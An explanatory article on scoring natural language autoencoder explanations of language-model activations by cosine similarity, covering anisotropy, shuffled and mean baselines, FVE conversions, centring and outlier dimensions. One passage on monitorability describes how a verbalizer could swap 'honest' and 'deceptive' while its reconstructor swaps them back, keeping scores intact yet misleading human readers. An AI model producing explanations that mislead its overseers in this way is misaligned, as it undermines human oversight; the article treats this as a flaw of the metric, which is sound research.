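# Cosine similarity as a measure of how faithful an activation explanation is

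## What is being scored: an activation, a text and a reconstruction

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers) point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use it to grade written explanations of a language model's internal states. One model describes an internal state in a few English sentences, and a second model tries to rebuild the state from those sentences alone. The grade is the cosine similarity between the original state and the rebuilt one. A high grade can seem like evidence that the sentences are faithful to the original state.

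### Activations and cosine similarity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at each token position accumulates the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and one token position. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that appears throughout this literature, an activation is a list of 3,584 numbers, and the model produces one at each of its 28 layers for every token.

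To compare two such lists, cosine similarity divides their dot product by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Multiplying b by ten leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), have a cosine of 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

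*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language introduction from Anthropic, explains that the company's researchers could not directly check whether an explanation of an activation was accurate, because they did not know what the activation encoded. They therefore trained a second model to reconstruct the activation from the explanation, and counted the explanation as good if the reconstruction was accurate.

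### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted intermediate code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method that most later work follows. The method uses one layer in the middle or later part of a target model, whose weights stay unchanged. Two other models, both built from the target, translate the layer's activations into English and back.

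The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its fixed prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces that token's own vector. The verbalizer then generates an explanation of four or five short snippets, totaling under 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after the chosen layer. It processes the explanation inside a second fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction, an estimate of the original activation.

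Fresh copies of the target model do these jobs badly. The verbalizer was not trained on inputs where a mid-layer activation replaces a word, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut snippets of text at random points, record the activation at the final token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the text up to that point by describing the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Claude sees only the text, not the activation, so its summary is a guess at the target model's processing. They then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

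The verbalizer and reconstructor are then trained jointly. The verbalizer samples explanations for a batch of activations, the reconstructor turns each explanation back into a vector, and the squared distance between that vector and the original is the error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward. For the open models, the reinforcement learning algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several explanations of the same activation and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward, which changes the spacing of the rewards but not their order, and add a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it was after the warm start.

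They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect recovery. The warm start alone, before the verbalizer is trained for reconstruction, typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, which is a good part of the 0.6 to 0.8 that the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reach.

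The team also released NLAs for four open models. The model card for the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, lists an FVE of 0.752 for activations taken after block 20. That figure comes from the training data, an even mix of chat transcripts and web text, so it doesn't measure how well the NLA performs on unfamiliar material.

### Why the squared error is a cosine

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues minimise a squared distance, yet their score is a cosine in other units, because they rescale activations to length 1. For any two vectors of length 1,

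‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a · b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

and a lower squared error is simply a higher cosine. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a squared error of 0.4. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, use a slightly different convention. They rescale each vector to length √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and average the error over coordinates. The reward comes out as −2(1 − cos): 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for one at right angles to the original, and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

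Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, notes that this scoring ignores the reconstruction's length by definition. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, writes the objective as maximising a cosine instead of minimising a squared error. The two objectives are equivalent only if both vectors have the same fixed length. If only the original is normalised, the squared error also penalises a reconstruction that has the right direction but the wrong length.

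### Chalnev's version

Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design and scored it directly by cosine similarity. Chalnev's *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) builds on activation oracles, which Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes as language models trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Chalnev wanted a general description instead of answers to set questions, but had no labelled examples. Cycle consistency provides a training signal without labels, because a translation from one language to another and back should end near where it started.

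Chalnev calls the verbalizer the "decoder" and the reconstructor the "encoder", which can confuse readers who know the Anthropic work. The activations come from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. A supervised warm-up uses about 50,000 examples of question answering and token prediction, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used summaries. The verbalizer then trains for 4,000 steps of GRPO, writing four candidate descriptions of each activation. The cosine between the original activation and each reconstruction determines which candidates the training reinforces.

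The cosine reaches about 0.8 with 128-token descriptions, which Chalnev takes as a sign that a lot of information is lost. A cosine of 0.8 is not comparable with an FVE of 0.8, because FVE measures the error against a different zero point. Some later work therefore reports several scores together. *Exploring Generalization in NLAs*, for example, gives the cosine alongside FVE, a retrieval score and a normalised error.

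### Three meanings of "faithful"

In one of Chalnev's examples, the input is a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob. At the token "She", the verbalizer wrote about a Sarah who gives away marbles. Whether that explanation is faithful depends on what "faithful" means.

The explanation may be faithful if "faithful" means sufficient, so that the text holds enough information for the reconstructor to recover the vector. The pattern of a female character handing countable objects to someone could account for much of the activation's direction. Anthropic used this standard when it counted an explanation as good if it led to an accurate reconstruction.

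It is not faithful if the word means that its claims are true, since there is no Sarah and there are no marbles. Dingeto uses the word in this sense for each claim, which must be true of the activation, and also requires the reconstruction to depend on the claim. Some claims are easier to check than others. Denamganaï separates truths that the conversation settles, such as who gave what to whom, from truths about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. A transcript is enough to show that there are no marbles, but only an experiment on the model can show whether the hint caused the answer.

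In the strictest usage, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) adopt in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what an activation contributes to the model's output. They imagine an explanation with two clauses, one naming the vocabulary that triggers the activation, such as "sorry" or "unfortunately", and the other interpreting the activation as a decision to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can locate the vector from the first clause alone, one could delete the second, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstruction. The example is hypothetical and presented as a limiting case, but it is enough to show that a correct account of an activation's role and a wrong one can get the same score.

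For contrast, Šekrst and Geld point to an experiment that does provide evidence about the role of an internal state. Anthropic researchers had found that Claude Haiku 3.5, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activates an internal feature for Texas before it answers "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the account of the Texas feature had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed to "Sacramento".

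A score on vectors addresses sufficiency directly but does not address the other two. It compares the original with the reconstruction, so the text affects the score only through the reconstructor's output. Even sufficiency is relative to that particular reconstructor. Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before producing its vector. Every reconstruction and score would stay the same, but a human reader would come away with the opposite belief about the model.

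Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that "nothing in this objective constrains the NLA explanation z to be human-readable". The explanation doesn't even have to be related in meaning to what the activation holds. In their early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up. The readability of a finished NLA therefore comes from the warm start and the penalty on drifting away from it, not from the score. Chalnev similarly warns that cycle consistency rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, whether or not the text describes the activation.

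Sufficiency and truth can also differ when a description omits something the activation encodes. Chalnev fed the model arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation at the trailing space. For problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to the activations) recovered the first digit every time. The verbalizer's descriptions did not contain the exact answer in any of 50 cases. Even if an answer had appeared, it would have been hard to tell whether it came from the activation, since a verbalizer that can guess the problem from the activation can also work out the answer itself.

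### Does a higher score mean a more faithful explanation?

A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. The objective guarantees neither truth nor causal role, so evidence has to show whether the score measures either. There is some reason for optimism about truth, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens to convey thousands of coordinates to a reconstructor that initially processed English in the ordinary way. Under those constraints, true statements may well be the most efficient way to convey the vector.

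Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results partly support this. They built five evaluations around information they could expect an activation to contain, and within each training run the explanations did better on them as FVE rose. Some of the gains were small; the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. The relation did not hold across models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than both Haiku NLAs throughout training but still came first on four of the five evaluations. The target models differ in too many ways for this to be a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE. The rate of false claims about the input also did not fall as FVE rose.

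A low score can also mislead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried using the reconstructor to grade labels from another method, the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions, each of which needs a label in words. They passed a direction's label through the reconstructor and took the cosine between the result and the direction itself. The scores were almost always very bad. They suspected a conceptual error in the comparison, probably because a dictionary direction lies outside the region that real activations occupy, and did not conclude that the labels were wrong.

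Even for sufficiency, a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning on its own. If the activations at a layer all point in roughly the same direction, a reconstructor could get a high cosine from an unrelated text.

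## Setting the zero point: what an uninformative explanation would score

In most language models, two activations from different documents usually have a clearly positive cosine, so 0 is too low a zero point for scoring explanations. Researchers call this tendency anisotropy and usually measure it by the mean cosine between unrelated activations, written A below. If A is 0.9, an explanation of the wrong activation can score about 0.9, so a reported cosine of 0.92 is only about 0.02 above what an uninformative explanation could score.

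### How similar unrelated activations are

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) averaged the cosine similarity between random words from different contexts at every layer of three early language models. Later papers build on this measurement. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last of the twelve layers.

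Ethayarajh also showed how this changes the way other scores should be read. Suppose the activations of one word in different sentences have a mean cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, context barely changes the word's activations, but if they average 0.99, two occurrences of the same word differ more than two random words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from that layer's scores. After the subtraction, GPT-2's activations for words in the same sentence were no more alike than those for words picked at random.

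Researchers disagree about what causes this anisotropy. One account blames rare tokens: training keeps pushing their vectors in the same direction, and the whole set of vectors drifts away from the origin. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that process characters or bytes, which rare tokens should affect much less. Those models were anisotropic too. So were speech models, where the mean cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer, and even an untrained transformer block produced vectors slightly more alike than its inputs. But "inherent" overstates these results, because two of the image transformers they tested were exceptions. MiT had roughly isotropic activations, and ViT had a low mean cosine at every layer.

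*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan et al., 2026) puts more weight on word frequency and on training dynamics that amplify a few directions. It also reviews evidence that anisotropy may help a model generalise, in which case it is a problem for measuring similarity but not for the model. Scoring explanations doesn't require knowing the cause, since A is easy to measure for a given model and layer.

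Recent measurements vary too much for a single value of A to serve for all language models, or even for all layers of one. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared 21 base models from five families, using 5,000 random pairs per layer. At the layers where each model's languages overlapped most, the mean cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, with Qwen3-8B at 0.99. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports about 0.8 for a Pythia model but only about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models. In the Llama models that *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examined, the mean cosine jumped in the second layer, fell again, stayed fairly level through the central layers and in most cases rose towards the end.

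### From the cosine to the fraction of variance explained

The fraction of variance explained already contains a correction for A, and the algebra is short. Rescale every activation h to length 1 and let m be the mean of the rescaled activations. Averaging the dot product over independent pairs h and h′ gives

A = E[h · h′] = m · m = ‖m‖²

so A is the squared length of the mean. When activations point every which way they cancel out and m is close to zero, and when they all point the same way m has a length close to 1. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports a second measure of anisotropy alongside the mean cosine: the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. For unit-length vectors that ratio is simply √A.

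Godey and colleagues did not find a link between anisotropy and the length of the mean vector across layers in every model. Two of their speech models, HuBERT and Whisper-base, were anisotropic, but their anisotropy did not track that length. This doesn't contradict the identity, because they averaged raw activations, and the length of a raw mean also depends on how long the activations are.

The identity lets us compute A quickly by averaging the rescaled activations and squaring the length of the result. With n activations, this estimate is too high by (1 − A)/n on average, because it includes each activation's dot product with itself. That error hardly matters for a few thousand activations. Taking the activations from different texts matters more, since those from neighbouring tokens of one document are related.

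Always predicting m leaves an average squared error of

E‖h − m‖² = 1 − ‖m‖² = 1 − A

which is the denominator of the FVE. The numerator is the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction also has length 1, that error is 2(1 − c), where c is the mean cosine between activations and their reconstructions. Hence

FVE = 1 − 2(1 − c)/(1 − A)

Setting the FVE to zero gives the break-even cosine, (1 + A)/2. If the cosine is below this value, the reconstructions have a larger squared error than the mean vector does. The break-even cosine is 0.5 when A is 0, 0.8 when A is 0.6, and 0.95 when A is 0.9.

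An FVE of 0.7, in the middle of the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for their finished NLAs, corresponds to a cosine of 0.85 at A = 0, 0.94 at A = 0.6 and 0.985 at A = 0.9. Conversely, a cosine of 0.94 corresponds to an FVE of 0.88, 0.7 or −0.2 at those values of A. Two papers could therefore report the same cosine for an excellent NLA and for one that does worse than always predicting the mean activation.

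High anisotropy also makes real progress look small when measured by cosine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on sixteen H100 GPUs to raise the FVE of their Gemma-3-27B NLA from 0.38 to 0.71. The cosine would have risen from 0.69 to about 0.86 with A = 0, but only from 0.969 to 0.986 with A = 0.9, a change that is easy to mistake for no improvement.

These formulas hold only if both vectors have length 1. If the reconstruction's length can vary, a shorter vector can reduce the squared error when the direction is uncertain. At the best length, a reconstruction with cosine c has an error of 1 − c² instead of 2(1 − c), and the cosine needed to match the mean vector drops from (1 + A)/2 to √A. Converting between a published FVE and a published cosine therefore requires knowing whether the code fixed the reconstruction's length at 1.

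### Four things to compare a score with

Several kinds of reconstruction use no information from the explanation, and they set very different baselines. The table gives the expected cosine and FVE of each. The shuffled row assumes unit-length reconstructions with the same mean as the activations.

| Uninformative reconstruction | Cosine | At A = 0.6 | At A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector of length 1 | 0 | cosine 0, FVE −4 | cosine 0, FVE −19 |
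| Reconstruction of another activation (shuffled) | A | cosine 0.60, FVE −1 | cosine 0.90, FVE −1 |
| Mean direction, rescaled to length 1 | √A | cosine 0.77, FVE −0.13 | cosine 0.95, FVE −0.03 |
| Mean vector at its own length | √A | cosine 0.77, FVE 0 | cosine 0.95, FVE 0 |

A reconstructor can very easily score higher than a random vector. Doing so shows that it has learned roughly where activations lie, which it could do without using any explanation.

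The shuffled baseline is more useful. It scores each reconstruction against the activation of a different text, which keeps all the reconstructor's biases and removes only the link between the explanation and its own activation. If the matched score is no higher than the shuffled one, there is no evidence that the explanations distinguish one activation from another. The baseline should be computed from the actual reconstructions, because it equals A only when their mean matches that of the activations. A reconstructor whose outputs stay near the average direction will have a shuffled score above A, up to √A if it produces the same vector every time.

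The mean direction is a higher baseline than the shuffled one, because √A is larger than A whenever A lies between 0 and 1. A reconstruction can therefore score between the two. At A = 0.6, for example, a cosine of 0.7 is well above the shuffled baseline of 0.6, so the explanation contains information about its activation. But always answering with the mean direction, without using any explanation, would score 0.77.

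The mean vector and the mean direction have the same cosine, but the mean vector is shorter and has the smaller squared error, so an FVE of 0 is a slightly stricter standard than beating a constant direction. The gap is large when A is small and almost zero when A is near 1.

The value of A used as a correction has to come from the activations being scored, because a value from another paper may not apply to them. Holmström and colleagues give A as 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. If that were true of the activations Chalnev used from the same model, a reconstructor that ignored its input could have scored 0.995. Chalnev's reconstructor was trained to maximise the cosine, so it would surely have reached at least that score, but it reached only about 0.8. Presumably the two sets of activations differ, either in the texts (Holmström and colleagues pooled ten languages) or in how the vectors were prepared,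 and a few outlier dimensions may be enough to account for the discrepancy.

### A score normalised to the floor

Dingeto builds the shuffled baseline into the score. The floor is the mean cosine between reconstructions and mismatched activations, and the normalised score is

r̃ = (c − floor)/(1 − floor)

so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Ethayarajh's correction only subtracted the baseline. Dividing by 1 − floor as well lets one compare layers with different amounts of anisotropy.

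This score and the FVE turn out to be the same quantity on two scales, provided the floor equals A. In that case 1 − r̃ = (1 − c)/(1 − A), which is half of 1 − FVE, and therefore

r̃ = (1 + FVE)/2

A floor-normalised score of 0.5 corresponds to an FVE of 0, and a score of 0 to an FVE of −1. Dingeto found r̃ = 0.84 for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA on web text. If the floor was close to A, this corresponds to an FVE of 0.68, somewhat below the model card's 0.752 on training data. The two FVEs agree fairly well, but a reader who saw 0.84 in one paper and 0.68 in another would probably think the first NLA was much better.

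The training reward that Blasi Núñez and colleagues use needs the same care. At A = 0.6, a shuffled explanation would get a reward of −0.8, which may look fairly good on a scale that goes down to −4.

### Layers where the descriptions are generic

In an independent reproduction of the NLA method on Qwen2.5-7B, the author trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on layer 20 only, then applied them without retraining to all 28 layers, using 2,000 texts from web pages, Wikipedia, PubMed, GitHub and Reddit. One baseline gave the verbalizer random noise instead of an activation and reconstructed from its output. The other, a shuffled baseline, paired the description from one text with the activation from another.

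Every layer beat the noise baseline by a statistically significant margin, but layers 0, 1 and 27 did not beat the shuffled baseline. In those three layers, the reconstructions resembled the layer's activations in general but showed no detectable sign that a description concerned its own text. With the noise baseline alone, the experiment would have seemed to show that a layer-20 NLA works at every layer.

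Between layers 10 and 25, the NLA did well on both comparisons, with a cosine above 0.50 and a positive FVE. A retrieval score, Recall@10, was consistent with this. The combination of cosine and FVE is a little odd, because for unit-length vectors a positive FVE at a cosine just above 0.5 requires A to be almost zero. Either the cosine was well above 0.5 even at the weakest of those layers, or the FVE calculation used a different convention for length. Publishing A for each layer would have shown which was the case.

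### When a constant direction wins

A test on competition mathematics produced a more troubling result for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The researchers gave language models about 900 fairly easy problems, asked for an immediate answer, and took the activation at the last position before the answer. They compared each reconstruction with a constant unit-length vector in the mean direction of the activations for such problems.

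Qwen's NLA had a larger average error than the constant. The problems might have been too hard for Qwen, which would leave little in the activation to describe, so the researchers looked at the 39 problems that Qwen solved among the 123 easiest. Only 10 of the 39 reconstructions had a smaller error than the constant.

The NLA's explanations still carried some information about which problem an activation came from, because reconstructions were closer to the activations for their own problems than to those for other problems. But they carried almost no information about the numbers. When the researchers changed the key number in a problem, the errors for matched and mismatched versions were about the same.

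Much of the trouble came from a bias the reconstructions shared. On this set of problems, their average direction differed from that of the real activations. The researchers subtracted the mean reconstruction from each reconstruction, added the mean of the real activations, and rescaled the result to length 1. With this correction alone, more than 75% of the reconstructions beat the constant. A more elaborate correction, fitted to minimise the error, overfitted badly. When the researchers fitted it on all problems but one and applied it to the remaining one, the average error was about twice that of the constant.

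The correction separates two faults that a single cosine combines. The reconstructor is wrong about the average activation for this kind of text, and the explanations fail to distinguish one problem from another. The first fault accounted for much of the error. The insensitivity to numbers is part of the second, and correcting the mean does not reduce it. Nor does the correction vindicate the original score, because it uses the mean of the true activations, which no explanation contained.

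This result and the FVE of 0.752 on the model card could also both be right. The card measures error against the mean of a broad mixture of chat and web text. The constant in the mathematics test is an average over activations that are already similar, because they come from the same kind of prompt at the same position. If A were 0.6 across broad text and 0.9 among mathematics problems, a reconstruction with a cosine of 0.94 would have an FVE of 0.7 against the broad mean and −0.2 against the mathematics mean. It would convey that the text is a mathematics problem, but too little about which one. These values of A are invented, but in general an explanation needs a higher cosine to beat a constant when the set of texts is narrower.

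The broad mean is the right comparison for learning what an unfamiliar activation is about. Readers who want to follow the reasoning inside a particular kind of problem should use the narrow mean and expect a much worse score.

### Subtracting the mean from the vectors

Centring changes the vectors themselves, whereas the corrections so far adjust only the score. It subtracts a mean activation μ from both the activation and the reconstruction, then takes the cosine of the two differences.

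centred cosine = cos(h − μ, ĥ − μ)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction. Dingeto describes the floor-normalised score as a "centered cosine", but the formula subtracts a number from a plain cosine instead of subtracting a vector. Subtracting the floor is still closely related to centring the vectors. If μ is the mean m of unit-length activations, the average of (h − m) · (ĥ − m) is exactly the matched cosine minus the shuffled cosine. Dividing this difference by 1 − A gives the mean centred cosine when the centred activations and reconstructions all have about the same length. The result equals Dingeto's score if the floor equals A. An FVE of 0.7 becomes a centred cosine of about 0.85 whether A is 0 or 0.9.

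In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) train a model to take an activation and write a text that produces a similar activation in the original model, Qwen3.6-27B. They score the text by running it through the original model, without a learned reconstructor, and taking the highest cosine between the target and the activation at any token. Training rewards the plain cosine, while the evaluation on held-out activations first subtracts a fixed mean from both activations to reduce the influence of the component that all activations share.

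On 486 held-out activations, a single generated text had a mean centred score of 0.76, while the best match from a search through 10 million tokens of web text scored 0.57. A single explanation from an NLA for the same model also scored 0.57. That number isn't comparable with the NLA's own reconstruction score, an FVE of about 0.75, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues fed the explanation to the original model as ordinary text, and the NLA was never trained to write text for that purpose. In their printed examples, the NLA's explanations scored highest when they nearly quoted the words at the end of the source. For one passage ending in "productive future R&D", an explanation containing "the future promising R&D" scored 0.79. For another passage, none of the four explanations scored above 0.34.

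Centring also changed a comparison between methods. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested two search algorithms, GCG and EPO, that look for a string of 32 tokens with a high plain cosine to the target. EPO also favours strings to which the model assigns high probability, while GCG can produce gibberish. GCG scored 0.034 higher than EPO on the plain cosine, but the lead disappeared on the centred cosine (difference −0.006, confidence interval −0.045 to 0.033). GCG's advantage apparently came from the direction that all activations share, which carries no information about the target. With only 64 targets and an original lead barely distinguishable from zero, this is modest evidence that optimising the plain cosine can raise the score in ways unrelated to the activation being explained.

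Even a centred score needs a baseline. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had the untrained model continue a fixed prompt without access to the target, and the best of eight continuations still scored 0.18 on average. Taking the maximum over all tokens, and then over eight texts, selects the largest of many small chance similarities, which raises the score. A method that samples more texts or writes longer ones benefits more from this selection, so the uninformative baseline should have the same number of attempts as the method being tested.

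### What centring leaves unsolved

The centred score depends on which texts are used to compute μ. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested their model on 21 further domains, including Thai, Hindi, several programming languages and formal proofs, and subtracted the same English mean in all of them. Anything that Thai activations share and English ones lack therefore still contributes to the score. Consistent with this, searching 10 million tokens of Thai for the best match to a Thai activation gave a mean centred score of 0.79, while the equivalent search in English gave 0.59. A shared Thai direction would produce such a gap, although they didn't test that explanation and there may be others. It is fairly safe to compare two methods on Thai, because a shared direction would raise both scores equally, but not to compare a score on Thai with a score on English.

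The texts generated for Greek had a mean centred score of 0.71, but a language classifier recognised only 36% of the top-scoring ones as Greek, compared with 84% of the best matches from real Greek text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier fails on short passages or whether text in the wrong language reaches such scores.

Subtracting a separate mean for each domain would remove the direction that activations on Thai text share, but also any credit for recognising Thai. Whether to do this depends on what the reader of the explanation already knows. An auditor who can see that the transcript is in Thai learns nothing from being told so, and should subtract the Thai mean.

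The mean used for centring also depends on whether activations are rescaled to length 1 before averaging. Rescaling weights them all equally, while averaging the raw activations gives more weight to long ones. The two means can point in different directions, so two groups can report different "centred cosines" for the same data.

The centred cosine also ignores how far a reconstruction moves from the mean, which the FVE takes into account. If a reconstruction moves in exactly the right direction but only a tenth of the right distance, its centred cosine is 1, while its FVE is 0.19 because 81% of the squared error remains. The centred cosine can also be unstable for activations very close to the mean. Little remains of them after the subtraction, so a small error in the reconstruction can change the score a lot. The FVE is therefore worth reporting alongside the centred cosine, with both computed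 from the same mean.

Centring a set of activations does not change its shape. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) notes, in choosing its measures, that subtracting a mean changes the average cosine but not IsoScore, which measures how evenly the activations use all the available dimensions. Sets of activations with the same average cosine can have very different shapes. Among the models Holmström and colleagues studied, Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both had a mean cosine of 0.99 between random activations, but covering 98% of the variance took 3,477 principal components in OPT-6.7B and two in Qwen3-8B. After centring, unrelated activations in either model would have an average cosine near zero, but in Qwen3-8B almost all the remaining variation would lie in a single plane.

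## Checking whether a few directions carry the score

If almost all the variation among a model's activations lies along one or two directions, a reconstruction can score well by getting those directions right, even if it misses everything else. The cosine and the FVE each give only a total over all directions, so neither shows which directions the agreement comes from. Splitting the total by direction shows this and takes only a few lines of code.

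### The cosine as a sum

A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so a cosine is one too. Coordinate i contributes

aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

and these contributions add up to cos(a, b). If a = (10, 1, 2) and b = (10, 2, −1), the dot product is 100 + 2 − 2 = 100 and both squared lengths are 105, so the cosine is 0.95. All of it comes from the first coordinate. On the other two coordinates alone, the vectors are at right angles.

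The same split works for a direction that mixes many coordinates. Suppose two vectors share a component along some direction, with the same sign, and it makes up a share w of each vector's squared length. Then

cos(a, b) = w + (1 − w) × cos(rest of a, rest of b)

With w = 0.9, two vectors whose remaining parts are unrelated still have a cosine of 0.9. If the remaining parts have a cosine of 0.5, the total is 0.95, and if they have a cosine of 0.8, it is 0.98. Everything from a useless account of the remaining content to a perfect one falls between 0.9 and 1. (If the shares differ, √(wₐw_b) replaces w and √((1 − wₐ)(1 − w_b)) replaces 1 − w.)

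When every activation has the same shared component and the rest averages to zero, w equals the anisotropy A, so the corrections for A account for it. They miss a component whose size varies between activations, because that variation is part of the variance that the FVE measures.

### Rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, applied the split by coordinate to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early language models. They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia. Each model's activations have 768 coordinates, so an even split would give each coordinate about 0.13% of the total.

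"All Bark and No Bite" (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a few coordinates supplied most of the mean cosine between random tokens in some layers. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.6% of a mean cosine of 0.98. In the last layer of GPT-2, three supplied 97% of a mean of 0.89, and in layer 11 of BERT, one supplied 88% of a mean of 0.51. The paper called these coordinates rogue dimensions, though "outlier dimensions" is now the more common name. After the five largest contributors were removed, the mean cosine was never above 0.25 in any layer of any model tested. The anisotropy that Ethayarajh had measured in GPT-2 and BERT therefore came mostly from a few coordinates.

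A coordinate that raises every cosine equally would do little harm, because the differences between pairs would still depend on the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also checked which coordinates make some pairs more similar than others. They computed each pair's cosine with and without the coordinates that contributed most, and measured how much of the variance in the full cosines the reduced ones explained. With one coordinate removed, the reduced cosines explained 4.6% of the variance in layer 11 of BERT and 2.8% in the last layer of XLNet. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed but only 23% with three removed. In these layers, ranking pairs by cosine came close to ranking them by one to three coordinates.

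Those coordinates took distinctive values at the first token of the input and at full stops, and had little to do with meaning. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine between first tokens of different inputs was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several remedies by checking whether cosines between words came closer to human ratings of how similar the words are. The most successful was standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

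zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, so none can dominate through its scale. This improved agreement with human ratings everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Another remedy, called all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and then removes the first few principal components, here seven. It generally helped, but agreement stayed poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each value by its rank among the vector's coordinates helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising did. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

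### Constant offsets and varying directions

Subtracting the mean failed there because the outlier coordinates vary widely from token to token as well as being large. If a coordinate has nearly the same large value at every token, centring removes the nearly constant amount it adds to every dot product, but centring does not reduce a coordinate's variance. One coordinate in the last layer of XLNet had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation below 1. After centring, that coordinate's variance was still high enough to dominate the cosine.

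Many recent language models have an extreme version of the varying kind, called massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) defines these as unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. According to its summary of earlier work, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed that these values can be mostly independent of the input and that they draw attention to the tokens that have them. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention even when no available token is relevant to its task, and much of this spare attention goes to a token called an attention sink, often the first token. Delisle and Tan describe massive activations as outliers that early feed-forward layers write to create such sinks.

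An invented example shows how this affects centring. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at 1% of tokens and 0 at the rest. The other coordinates, which hold the content, have a mean of zero and an average squared length of 100. The outlier coordinate then has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9,900, so it accounts for 99% of the total variance, and PC1 points along it.

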